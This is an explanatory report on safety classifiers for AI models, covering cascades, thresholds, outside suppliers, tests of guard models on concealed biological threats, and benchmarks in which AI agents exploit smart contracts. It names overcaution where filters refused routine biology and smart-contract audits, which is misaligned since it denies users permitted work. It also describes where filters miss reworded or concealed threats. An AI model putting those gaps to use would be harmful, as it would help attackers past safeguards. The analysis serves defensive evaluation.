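# Safety filters for AI models built by outside domain specialists: how they would be made, tested, paid for and held liable

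## What safety classifiers do and who builds them now

Companies that offer large AI models to the public screen users' requests and the models' answers, mainly with safety classifiers. A safety classifier is a model that labels a request or an answer as harmful or acceptable so that the company can block or review it. Screening matters most where an answer could contribute to large-scale harm, which at present means mostly biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In these fields, a non-specialist often cannot tell a dangerous question from an ordinary one. For example, a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may type nearly the same sentence. A request is called dual-use when its answer can serve both legitimate work and harm.

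AI developers mostly build their own safety classifiers. They could instead use a specialist filter, meaning a safety classifier for one hazard domain, built wholly or partly by an outside organisation. The supplier might be a biosecurity institute, a firm that audits smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain), or a company that secures the control systems of power stations and factories. How much of the work an outsider could do depends on how the screening works.

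### From a score to a decision

A developer can stop a model from giving a harmful answer in two ways, by training it to refuse or by putting a classifier around it. Training changes the model's parameters, which only the developer can do if the model is closed. A classifier is separate software, so a third party could conceivably supply it.

Safety classifiers can screen the request before it reaches the model, or the answer after the model writes it. Developers commonly do both, because either text can mislead when read alone. A harmless-looking request sometimes leads to a harmful answer, and an alarming one sometimes leads only to textbook information. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on the system that protects Anthropic's Claude models, score the request and answer together.

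A safety classifier usually outputs a number. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey by the leading developers' industry body, describes custom-trained classifiers that give each text a probability of containing harmful material. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which the filter flags a text. If a text scores 0.7, the filter passes it at a threshold of 0.8 but flags it at 0.6. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. The choice is as much a policy decision as an engineering one, because it determines how many legitimate users a company will inconvenience for each extra harmful case it stops.

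Judging a filter requires both its detection rate and its false-positive rate. The detection rate, which engineers often call recall, is the share of harmful cases that the filter flags, and the miss rate is the share that it doesn't. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. A filter that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, but it also flags every harmless case.

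A buyer also needs the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, because it determines what a flag is worth. Suppose that 100 of every million conversation turns are harmful, and that a filter has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 95 of the harmful turns and about 1,000 of the harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in eleven is right. With detection rate *d*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of flags that are right is

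*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Raise *f* to 1%, which still sounds respectable, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is right.

These figures are roughly realistic. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed past conversations with the model and forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. Requests for help with biological weapons are presumably much rarer than harassment. For false positives, *Constitutional Classifiers++* first fixes each system's refusal rate at 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, then measures how often attacks succeed. It would be sensible for a buyer to do the same, first setting the refusal rate that ordinary users will tolerate and then testing what the filter catches at that rate.

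### Two stages

A classifier good enough to judge a hard case in virology is slow and takes a lot of compute, and nearly all traffic has nothing to do with virology. The usual solution is a cascade, in which a model that needs little compute screens all traffic and passes anything that might matter to the more demanding classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, traces the idea to work by Viola and Jones in 2001 on finding objects in images, where a layer that needed little computation quickly discarded most of the empty candidates.

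OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a two-stage filter for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out content in the domain, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner then compares that content with a detailed taxonomy of harms. OpenAI's filter for GPT-5.6 covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its first tier checks only whether a conversation touches one of these subjects. The second tier identifies which part of the taxonomy, if any, the answer falls under, and blocks answers that the taxonomy ranks as high risk.

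The first tier needs high recall, but it can wrongly flag many harmless turns because the second tier checks everything it flags. Suppose that, in the same million turns with 100 harmful ones, the first tier flags 98% of the harmful turns and 5% of the harmless ones. That false-positive rate would be intolerable if each flag meant a refusal. Here, it means the second tier checks about 50,000 turns instead of a million. If the second tier catches 95% of the harmful turns that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the cascade blocks 93 harmful turns and about 1,000 harmless ones. Improving the second tier can't catch the two harmful turns the first tier missed, because they never reach it.

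OpenAI reported that the whole GPT-5.6 cascade had a detection rate of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity on a deliberately difficult test set. The set mixed borderline cases from real traffic, cases from the company's investigators and synthetic cases, so the figures do not estimate what share of real misuse gets through. OpenAI did not publish a false-positive rate alongside them, and a buyer offered a filter with only detection rates should ask for one. Even with a first tier that needs little computing power, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power in some launches.

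Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has added a different kind of first-line check, an activation classifier, which monitors patterns in the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. When the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check reviews it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the best linear probe, a simple formula applied to such activations, resisted attacks nearly as well as small stand-alone classifiers. The paper suggests that probes could serve as the first stage of a cascade.

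This trend puts outside suppliers at a disadvantage. Activation patterns differ from model to model, so OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each one. An outside supplier would need access to a closed model's internals at every release. The first stage is therefore becoming work that only the developer can do. Outsiders have more to offer in the second stage, where knowledge of the hazard matters.

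### Labelled examples or a written policy

Most older classifiers learn from examples. People collect thousands of texts, label each as safe or unsafe under a set of rules, and train a model on them. The training data doesn't include the rules, so the classifier has to infer them from what the unsafe texts have in common, as OpenAI notes of its own earlier tools. These classifiers can be fast, accurate and cheap to run, but the examples take time and money to produce, and changing the rules requires new labels and retraining.

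The newer kind of classifier takes its rules as an input. One example is gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model (a general-purpose safety classifier published for anyone to use) that OpenAI released for download in October 2025. It takes a written policy and the text to classify, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A company can change what the model catches by editing the policy. OpenAI recommends this method when a harm is new or changing, the domain is too subtle for a small classifier, examples are scarce, or a verdict that people can inspect matters more than speed. Most of these conditions apply to the hazards that specialists know best.

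According to the same announcement, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard working from the policy alone, and a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It is also unclear how well guard models follow a policy that differs from the one they were trained on. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that guard models are often tied to their own taxonomy, but *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) cites the original work on Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, as evidence that training on several kinds of harm carries over to criteria the model was not trained on. Both can be true, so a specialist should test a guard model on a new policy before relying on it.

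Some filters combine the two methods. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are trained models, but explicit written rules on permitted and restricted content guide their training. A specialist's written definition is therefore useful under all of these methods, though the work needed to turn it into a functioning filter varies.

### Four things an outsider can supply

The least an outside specialist can supply is a hazard definition, a written list of the topics and details a filter must catch and the neighbouring ones it must let through. Classifiers that can read a written policy have made these definitions far more valuable, because a developer can use one almost unchanged. The supplier needs no machine-learning staff and never sees a user's conversation. However, a definition precise enough to be useful may also help someone who wants to cause harm. For that reason, OpenAI keeps its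 detailed biological scenarios from the public, though it shares them with selected third parties. In *OpenAI’s new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025), the computer scientist John Thickstun also warns that industry-wide use of one company's standards would entrench one particular view of safety. Definitions from several outside bodies would partly address this, though each body would bring its own priorities.

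The next form is labelled data. Experts mark real or invented exchanges as harmful or acceptable, and the developer uses their labels to train or test a classifier. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts, so it already depends on this kind of labour. The developer controls the model and the threshold, and specialists have no further influence after labelling unless someone pays for new labels as the hazard changes.

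A supplier can go further and deliver a trained classifier, which the developer runs on its own machines. The developer keeps conversations in-house and can still set the threshold, but it depends on a model whose training it did not oversee. Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, offers AI developers classifiers of this kind for training data, user inputs and model outputs.

The fullest form is a hosted screening service, where the developer sends content to the supplier's servers and receives a verdict. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, points them to Google's Content Safety API and the Internet Watch Foundation's Image Intercept. Google's service classifies images and videos and ranks them for review. Image Intercept matches images against a list of known abuse material and requires little technical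 skill from the small firms that use it. A hosted supplier can keep its definition and its model secret and update both quickly, but users' content leaves the developer's systems and every check adds a delay. The delay alone might rule out hosted screening for a chatbot that prints its answer word by word, except as a second stage that checks very little of the traffic.

### What the leading developers do

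Input and output monitoring is standard among the large developers. In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum found that the safety frameworks of all its member firms included it, and that some also included custom-trained classifiers. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research institute, counts both monitoring and access controls among five current safeguard practices.

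Anthropic's practice in 2026 shows how monitoring and access work together. When the company released Claude Fable 5 in June, the system handed certain flagged questions in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model instead of refusing them, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a revision that cut the biology hand-offs by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly benefiting people with everyday questions about health and schoolbook biology. The size of the cut shows that the original filter was too broad, an error that a specialist's list of harmless neighbouring topics ought to reduce.

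Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 says the company chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable, and accepted that its classifiers would continue to block some benign work. Vetted users can apply for the same model with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.1. This kind of programme, called trusted access, gives them answers that are refused to the public. It removes some of the pressure to loosen the public filter's threshold, because a researcher whom the filter blocks can apply for trusted access instead.

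OpenAI runs similar programmes for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same two tiers and activation classifiers as for GPT-5.6, now applied to a model that the company rates at its highest level of cyber capability. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples OpenAI uses to test its monitors, 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders attended a workshop on future threats, and four private firms tried to break the safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the protected model on its own list of requests. The model refused 82.9% of those that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. Some of the shortfall must be plain misses, but some may be disagreement about which requests to refuse, and the percentages do not separate the two. These outside experts advise and test, but the card does not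 name an outside vendor's filter for biology or cybersecurity anywhere in the working system.

In one disclosed case, OpenAI relies on an independent supplier, Thorn, to help detect child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that the company runs Thorn's classifier on user uploads to detect abuse material that no list yet contains, and matches uploads against Thorn's vetted library of known material. No frontier developer has publicly said that it relies on an independent vendor's filter for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or industrial control. The closest case is the nuclear-weapons classifier that Anthropic developed with a US government agency, which is a partner rather than a vendor.

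Developers' silence about outside suppliers of filters is only weak evidence that they have none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, and OpenAI's published account is a summary of an internal report that leaves out details useful to attackers. It could easily have left out a contract with a small biosecurity firm. OpenAI named Thorn and some of its outside testers, including SecureBio, but not the four firms that tried to break its safeguards, so it might or might not name a supplier of filters.

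The child-safety case may have come first because of US law, which makes it illegal to possess or create child sexual abuse material. OpenAI complains that the law therefore bars it from testing its models with such material, even in simulated form. This gives developers a strong reason to go to an organisation that specialises in the subject. They have a similar reason with nuclear weapons, because the government holds the knowledge and classifies it. In biology and cybersecurity, much of the relevant knowledge is open and developers can hire people who have it, so a specialist who wants to sell a filter has to offer something developers could not get by hiring.

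## What a biosecurity filter must catch and who could supply it

The wording of a biology request is a poor guide to its danger, so a biosecurity filter has to catch hazards that the wording doesn't reveal and let through harmless work that sounds dangerous. An ordinary-sounding request can come with a hazardous sequence, the long string of letters that biologists use to record DNA or a protein. More often, a harmless request sounds alarming. Most people who ask about Ebola or Salmonella are working on tests, vaccines or basic research.

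### Guard models on biological tasks

In the one detailed public test, the guard models that anyone can download did badly both at catching concealed threats and at letting routine research through. LatchBio, a biology-software company, tested six of them on 73 tasks, of which 33 concealed a threat and 40 were routine research. It posted the results in August 2026 as *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. The tasks came from the company's own benchmark, BioSecBench-Refusal. Because guard models cannot open files, the company pasted the accompanying data files into the text. Each model classified each task three times, and the majority verdict counted.

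Two of the six accept a written policy: OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, which the French developer Mistral had released a few days earlier. LatchBio gave both the same short policy on biological weapons. The other four used their built-in categories.

| Guard model | Threats flagged (of 33) | Routine tasks wrongly flagged (of 40) | Right verdicts (of 73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 25 | 22 | 43 |
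| Nemotron (Nvidia) | 3 | 5 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 8 | 11 | 37 |
| Shieldstral (Mistral), strictest threshold | 8 | more than 20 | fewer than 28 |
| A filter that flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The last row is for comparison. Llama Guard 4 had the best score of the six, beating a filter that does nothing by three tasks. It caught 76% of the threats but refused 55% of the routine work. With so few tasks, the gap between those two percentages is only slightly larger than chance might produce. No company could rely on such a filter to block answers. It would also make a poor first stage in a cascade, because about a quarter of the threats would never reach the second stage.

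Shieldstral returns a score, so in principle a user can tune the threshold. LatchBio found that tuning didn't help, because routine tasks scored 0.072 on average and threats only 0.005. The threshold with the most correct verdicts was the one that let everything through. A randomly chosen threat scored higher than a randomly chosen routine task 41% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With 33 threats and 40 routine tasks, a score that carried no information would often land this far from 50%, so LatchBio's description of the ranking as backwards is a little too strong.

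The guards tended to wrongly refuse requests that contained certain names. Five of the six refused a Salmonella genome-engineering toolkit, a gene drive against malaria (a genetic change designed to spread through wild mosquitoes), a mouse model of multiple sclerosis and a study of how a meningitis virus binds. Four refused an Ebola diagnostic test. LatchBio suspects that the guards learned to associate these words with outbreaks during training. The refusals fit that explanation, but the company did not run the experiment that would settle it.

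The guards often flagged content under absurd categories. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, classified the malaria gene drive as sexual content, and Llama Guard 4 classified the Ebola test as code interpreter abuse. Llama Guard 4 has a category that covers biological weapons, but over the repeated runs it applied that category 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to threats. It flagged most of the threats it caught as code abuse, apparently because they came with a script or a data file. Recognizing weapons therefore contributed little to its 76% detection rate, and buyers should not expect the same rate for requests that look different.

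Because gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, its errors are easier to diagnose. It cited the policy in at least 72% of runs and usually discussed dual use, so its reasoning addressed the right subject. But in 84% of its runs on threats, it concluded that the request was legitimate. In the example that LatchBio quotes, it asserted that the work was ordinary without analysing the sequence. It made the opposite mistake on the malaria gene drive. Its reasoning acknowledged the defensive purpose but concluded that a specific engineering design would give too much help.

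That second verdict is partly due to how the policy was written. The policy exempted defensive work only if it gave no "meaningful uplift" towards a weapon, and it listed no examples of similar but harmless work, so a careful reader could have reached the same verdict. A proper hazard definition would specify how to treat gene drives for disease control. The test therefore measures how these two guards perform with a few sentences of instruction, not with a specialist's full definition.

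When given raw sequence data, WildGuard, a fairly small guard model, sometimes repeated one line over and over or printed invented DNA instead of a verdict. None of the other guards did this.

LatchBio says it tested only the screening of inputs, not the complete systems that the leading developers run. The company also wrote the tasks and decided which ones were threats. It sells software to the scientists whom over-cautious filters inconvenience, so it has an interest in showing that filters block good research. Its post contains mistakes, too. For instance, it gives Nemotron an overall score of about 28%, but the detection and acceptance rates in the same post work out at 52%. Even so, 8 threats out of 33 is not a good result, and these caveats do not easily account for the reasons the guards gave. LatchBio had earlier found that the public services of four leading developers also tended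 to refuse routine work more than concealed threats, so the weakness may not be confined to free models.

### BioSafe-Guard and its training prompts

If general guard models fail because they know too little biology, a filter built on biological text should do better. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented attempt, BioSafe-Guard, which was built to catch only requests to design protein toxins. The team, mostly at Peking University, started with BioLinkBERT, a small language model pretrained on biomedical papers, and trained it further on 600 prompts, half asking for a toxin and half for a harmless protein. The filter estimates the probability that a request asks for a toxin and blocks the request if the probability is above 0.5.

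BioSafe-Guard caught 624 of 631 toxin requests (98.9%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 300 harmless ones (1%). Llama Guard 3, an older version of Meta's guard model, caught about 85% and wrongly flagged 11.3%.

Quan and colleagues also report results for the filter in front of 32 language models. The filter checks only the request, so it blocks the same 624 prompts for every model, and the results amount to one test of the filter rather than 32. Only the models' answers to the remaining seven prompts vary. The team measured the functional harmfulness rate, the share of prompts for which a model answers with a sequence that separate software rates both as a plausible protein and as toxic. This rate ran as high as 50.7% without the filter and never exceeded 0.5% with it. Because only seven prompts got through, the filtered rate could not have exceeded 1.1% even if a model had answered all seven with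 a toxin. Nobody made any of these proteins, so the rate counts only predicted toxins.

The 98.9% is less informative the more closely the test prompts resemble the training prompts. No prompt appears in both sets, but according to Hugging Face's *BioSafe-Guard* model card, the training prompts came "from one template", which the team filled in with entries from a public protein database. The 631 test prompts come from the same database and mostly from a single English template. For the 300 harmless test prompts, Quan and colleagues used the same procedure, then checked that none mentioned toxins, virulence or pathogens.

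That last step makes the test much easier than the real task. The harmless prompts ask for things like ordinary metabolic enzymes, and none involve an antivenom project or vaccine study, so a filter could get nearly everything right by flagging words related to toxins. In the team's own checks on the training data, only 6 of 600 prompts received a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. One would expect such near-perfect separation from an easy problem.

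The comparison classifiers in the same study are better evidence than the headline figure. Quan and colleagues trained BERT, a general-purpose language model with no biomedical background, on the same 600 prompts. Its smaller version caught 97.8% of the toxin requests, about one percentage point less than BioSafe-Guard. This suggests that almost all of the performance on this test came from having seen the template rather than from knowing biology.

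The results change on text that does not follow the template. The larger version of BERT wrongly flagged just 0.7% of the 300 harmless test prompts. But when the team used it to filter ordinary biology exam questions for another model, that model's score fell from 94.0% to 55.5%, because the filter blocked questions that had nothing to do with toxins. A filter can evidently do almost perfectly on the harmless test prompts and still block too many everyday biology questions to be useful. With BioSafe-Guard, the same model's score fell by less than one point. Biomedical training also helped when the team tested reworded requests. In the hardest case, BioSafe-Guard's detection rate fell to 80% and the smaller BERT's to 54%, while three general guard models caught 8% or less.

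The training and test prompts are too alike for the 98.9% score to predict how well the filter would work in real use. The study does show that, among small classifiers trained on the same examples, the one pretrained on biomedical papers made far fewer mistakes on new material. The exact percentages are uncertain because each reworded set contained only 50 prompts, but a gap of 26 points is too large to be due to chance.

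All seven missed prompts concern proteins that the database lists as toxins but that researchers study for medical, agricultural or other ordinary purposes. The three false alarms concern harmless research proteins that come from ticks or disease-causing bacteria. Quan and colleagues conclude that no filter reading a single request can fully resolve such cases, because a legitimate request and a harmful one may have the same text.

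A developer could not readily deploy BioSafe-Guard. The team reviews every application for the trained model by hand, and the licence forbids commercial use. The filter covers only protein toxins, and only requests in a fairly standard form. Its Hugging Face card describes it as a research artefact and a baseline for other work, which seems fair.

### Screening sequences and targets

BioSafe-Guard screens what a person asks for, but it cannot tell whether the sequence a model writes in reply is dangerous. General language models also do this poorly. Quan and colleagues tested five of them on 631 answers from another model, 320 of which the researchers' software had rated as plausible and toxic. The best model flagged 56 of the 320 and wrongly flagged 49 other answers. The other four models each flagged between zero and four.

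The question may explain some of that failure. The judges had to classify each answer as a genuine biosecurity threat or not, and a sensible biologist might say no to a short toxin-like sequence that nobody has made. When asked only whether a sequence was toxic, several judges flagged most of the toxic ones, but mainly because they flagged nearly everything. Quan and colleagues suggest the judges failed because predicting a protein's shape or toxicity takes calculation, which a model cannot replace by reasoning over the letters of its sequence. Stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested, but would probably still do better running specialised software than guessing, and much of that software is free.

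One way to avoid judging new sequences is to screen what goes into a design tool. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, has built a prototype that does this for tools that design binders, which are proteins that attach to other proteins. Users of these tools must name the protein they want to bind, called the target. Yassif, Teran and Palmer explain in *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails* that a newly designed binder may resemble nothing in nature, so comparing it with known hazards could miss it. But the target is usually a known protein, and one can list those that matter most to human health.

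The prototype checks the target against such a list with a protein language model, which is trained on protein sequences as a chatbot is trained on text. The model turns each protein into a set of numbers, called an embedding, that partly captures its structure and function. Proteins with similar functions should have similar embeddings even if their sequences differ, so the screen can flag relatives of a listed target as well as the target itself. This is an advantage over the usual screening of DNA orders, which mostly looks for similar sequences.

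Yassif and colleagues call the prototype a "very early version" and a proof of principle, and say that both the method and the list of targets need more work. Their article gives no detection rate or false-positive rate. The false-positive rate will matter a great deal because many medicines also work by binding to proteins that are vital to health, so a screen based on a list of sensitive targets will flag drug designers as well as anyone who means harm. This is presumably why the article recommends combining the screen with trusted access, of the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic already offer for their scientific products.

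The NTI screen is also meant for a different customer, since it would sit in front of a protein-design tool, whereas most specialist filters would sit around a chatbot. Yassif and colleagues observe that protein-design tools have almost no safeguards at present. The two settings are beginning to merge, because a general model can now operate a design tool for a user. A developer that allows this could screen the target when the model calls the tool, without having to interpret the whole conversation.

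SecureMaxx works at the same point but screens DNA and protein sequences. A small team built the prototype in under 48 hours at a London hackathon. Instead of training a model, the team gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 a tool that looks a sequence up in a collection of 405 human-virus sequences and in SecureDNA, an existing screening service for DNA orders. Claude decides when to call the tool, which returns a plain-language description of the sequence.

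In the simplest trial, the team asked Claude to do a routine programming task on ten harmless and ten hazardous sequences. Claude refused none of them without the tool, but with it refused seven of the hazardous ones and still none of the harmless ones. Across all the trials, the tool raised the refusal rate for hazardous sequences from 0–30% to 70–100%, and each check took less than two seconds.

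Those figures are encouraging for two days' work, but with only ten sequences, seven refusals are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. In one transcript that the team offers as typical, the program crashed after the screening step, and the team counted the crash as a refusal. Claude also did not always call the tool in larger jobs. A developer could avoid this by running the check automatically whenever a sequence appears, instead of leaving the decision to the model. To show that the tool does not harm ordinary use, the team reports a drop of less than 1% on HellaSwag, but HellaSwag tests everyday common sense and does not measure how often the tool would obstruct a virologist.

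### Sentinel, a commercial product

Sentinel is the only one of these filters that a company has tried to sell. Lunai Bioworks (2026), a small Californian drug-discovery and biodefence company, announced Sentinel's "deployment" as a safety layer for language models and scientific models in a January press release. Sentinel assesses molecules that a model is about to suggest and blocks those that look like poisons or chemical weapons. It would not help with viruses or bacteria, although the release calls it a biosecurity product.

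Lunai Bioworks says Sentinel rests on a model trained on about 550 million public chemical structures and refined with the company's own toxicology data, including results from tests on living organisms. A developer could download the public structures itself but could not easily reproduce years of toxicity experiments, so data of this kind might justify buying a filter from outside. The company also claims that Sentinel can recognise danger in new molecules for which no public toxicity data exists. The release gives no test results to support this claim, such as a detection rate, a false-positive rate or a comparison with free toxicity predictors, and it names no customer.

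Judging by its accounts, the company is unlikely to have a significant customer. Lunai Bioworks' *Quarterly Report (Form 10-Q)* (2026) shows service revenue of $20,942 for the nine months to the end of March, all of it from the last three months. For the full year to June, Quartr's *Lunai Bioworks Q4 2026 earnings summary*, an automated digest of the company's filings, reports revenue of $51,992, all from a single customer for research services, and no product sales. In April the company announced its first paid defence collaboration, which it described as screening chemical compounds in the laboratory and by computer. This research service is different from filtering an AI model's output.

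By mid-October, Lunai Bioworks had less than a month's cash, according to Quartr. On October 22, the company announced that it had received a letter from the Nasdaq stock exchange and intended to delist its shares (Lunai Bioworks, 2026). Whether or not Sentinel works, a developer that had built it into a product would now be looking for a replacement.

None of the other three projects has disclosed a customer, though none of them is really for sale. The evidence on each is uneven:

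| Filter | What it screens | What it draws on | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioSafe-Guard | Requests to design protein toxins | A biomedical language model and 600 prompts | 98.9% detection, 1% false positives, on prompts much like the training set |
| NTI prototype | Target proteins given to a binder-design tool | A protein language model and a list of sensitive targets | A proof of principle, without error rates in NTI's article |
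| SecureMaxx | DNA and protein sequences | Existing databases, no training | 7 of 10 hazardous and 0 of 10 harmless sequences refused in the simplest trial |
| Sentinel | Chemical molecules | 550 million public structures and private toxicology data | Company claims only |

### Where biological expertise is needed

Several of the failures in LatchBio's test have little to do with specialist knowledge. A more capable general model should be less likely to classify malaria control as sexual content or lose its place in a long string of letters, and the leading developers already have such models. OpenAI's protected GPT-6 Astra made far fewer errors in SecureBio's test than any of these guards made in LatchBio's, though the two tests used different requests and OpenAI's system has several layers. Still, an outsider whose main selling point is that its filter doesn't block requests just for mentioning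 Ebola will probably find that the next general model can do the same.

Cost complicates this, because the early stages of a cascade need small models. BioSafe-Guard suggests that biomedical training can make up for some of a small model's limitations. But BioLinkBERT is public, and any AI company could train a filter on 600 prompts with little effort, so it may not need an outside supplier to get the benefit of biomedical training.

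The case for a specialist supplier is stronger for sequences. The software for comparing them exists, and the SecureMaxx team connected it to a model with only a weekend's worth of work. But it takes expertise to decide which sequences, targets or molecules belong on the list that the software checks against, which close relatives are harmless, and what to add as the science advances. Such a list, like a detailed hazard definition, is also dangerous to publish. A specialist body that kept one confidential and answered queries about it would offer something that a better general model does not. The same is true of private toxicity data like that which Lunai says it has, if someone can show that it improves the predictions.

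Biologists are also needed to decide what a filter should block. The prompts that BioSafe-Guard got wrong concern proteins with both harmful and ordinary uses, and gpt-oss-safeguard had trouble with the gene drive because its policy did not specify how much engineering help was too much. A more capable model would apply a rule more faithfully, but the rule has to come from people who know which steps are hard and which details are already in textbooks. Outside specialists could provide this expertise, but developers can also hire or consult biologists themselves, as OpenAI does.

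Some requests could come from either a drug designer or a poisoner, and neither a biologist nor a better model could tell which from the request alone. Knowing who is asking and what else they have asked would help, and a developer is better placed than an outside supplier to know either.

It is still unclear how well a strong general model would work as a filter if it had a good definition of the hazard. LatchBio gave its two adaptable guards a policy of a few sentences, and Quan and colleagues compared their filter with guard models that had no detailed definition. A fairer test would give a leading model a definition written by specialists and compare it with a specialist filter on harmless requests chosen to resemble the harmful ones.

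## Filters for smart contracts and industrial control

People who protect smart contracts and people who steal from them do much the same work, so a request about a contract could usually come from either.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, the shared public record behind a cryptocurrency. It holds money and pays it out according to its code, so people can trade or lend without a bank. No employee approves the payments, and usually anyone can read the code. If the code has a flaw, a stranger may be able to withdraw other people's money, and the payment can rarely be reversed. In November 2025, a thief used a rounding error in Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application, to take more than $120 million, according to a study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues of how well AI models can attack smart contracts.

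### Why an auditor and a thief ask for the same thing

The owners of a smart contract hire auditors to find flaws before thieves do. An auditor who suspects a flaw has to show that it is real, often by writing a proof of concept, a short program that exploits the flaw on a private copy of the blockchain. A thief needs much the same program, but runs it on the real blockchain. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that has carried out more than 900 security audits, argues that tests of AI auditors should count a flaw as valid only if it comes with a working proof of concept.

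A request to find a flaw in a smart contract and write a working exploit is routine in an audit, but it is also an obvious first step in a theft. The contract itself is little help in telling the two apart, because its code is usually public and having a copy does not show that the person owns the contract or has permission to test it.

Xiao and colleagues came across both kinds of user. In October 2025 they ran two AI agents (models that can use tools and carry out tasks in many steps) on simulated copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws. While the researchers were still arranging a rescue for the first contract, an anonymous volunteer withdrew the money at risk and returned it to its owners. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000. The volunteer and the thief both had to work out how to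 get money out of a contract that wasn't theirs, so their requests would have given a filter little basis for telling them apart.

Blocking everything of this kind can also block legitimate work. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* collected complaints from people who build and check contracts. Joseph Delong, who runs the company Colossus Pay, said the model "outright refuses to do a smart contract audit". The founder of a wallet-recovery tool found it too sensitive even for building an ordinary application. These complaints are too few to establish a false-positive rate, but they come from the users whom a specialist's list of harmless related tasks would be meant to protect.

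Anthropic now tells users that its general models will help them find vulnerabilities in their own source code, but that its classifiers may interrupt exploit validation. This is a sensible limit if the filter can't tell who is asking, because a proven exploit is worth far more to a thief than a suspected flaw. However, honest auditors without trusted access may not get help proving the flaws they find.

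### Tests that run the attack

A filter can't determine intent from such a request, but its builders can test whether a given answer would have worked. This is much easier with smart contracts than with toxins, because a blockchain always computes the same result from the same starting point. Researchers can copy its state from just before a real theft, run an attack on the copy and measure how much money the attack takes.

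SCONE-bench, which Xiao and colleagues built in a project with Anthropic, is a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) made up of 405 smart contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an AI agent gets the source code, a private copy of the blockchain and an hour to write an attack. The system then runs the attack, so nobody has to judge whether it looks plausible. The attack succeeds if the agent's balance rises by at least 0.1 of the blockchain's own currency, a margin that rules out trivial gains.

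Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, taking $550.1 million in simulated money. The models may have remembered some of these exploits, since accounts of the thefts were public before the developers trained them. Of the contracts robbed after the training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19, or 56%, worth up to $4.6 million. Two of the 19 account for 92% of that value, so the total depends heavily on which contracts happened to hold a lot of money. On the contracts with no known flaws, GPT-5 found exploits worth $3,694 at a cost of $3,476, a profit of $218.

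These results are now out of date. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark in May on 12 thefts reported after January 1, 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners, succeeded on all 12 within eight attempts at each, taking $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

Only two months earlier, by contrast, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) gave five agents 22 recent thefts to reproduce in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, although the best agent they tested could identify the flaw in 65% of the cases it completed. The two tests used different thefts and different rules, which may explain part of the gap but probably not most of it. A filter designed in March to let exploit requests through because models couldn't act on them would have been out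 of date by May.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* responds to EVMbench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in February 2026 with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes three tasks. An agent must find the flaws in a set of contracts, repair them without breaking anything, or drain the money from a test copy. The flaws come from 40 audits, mostly public competitions to find them. In the draining task, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was released about six months earlier.

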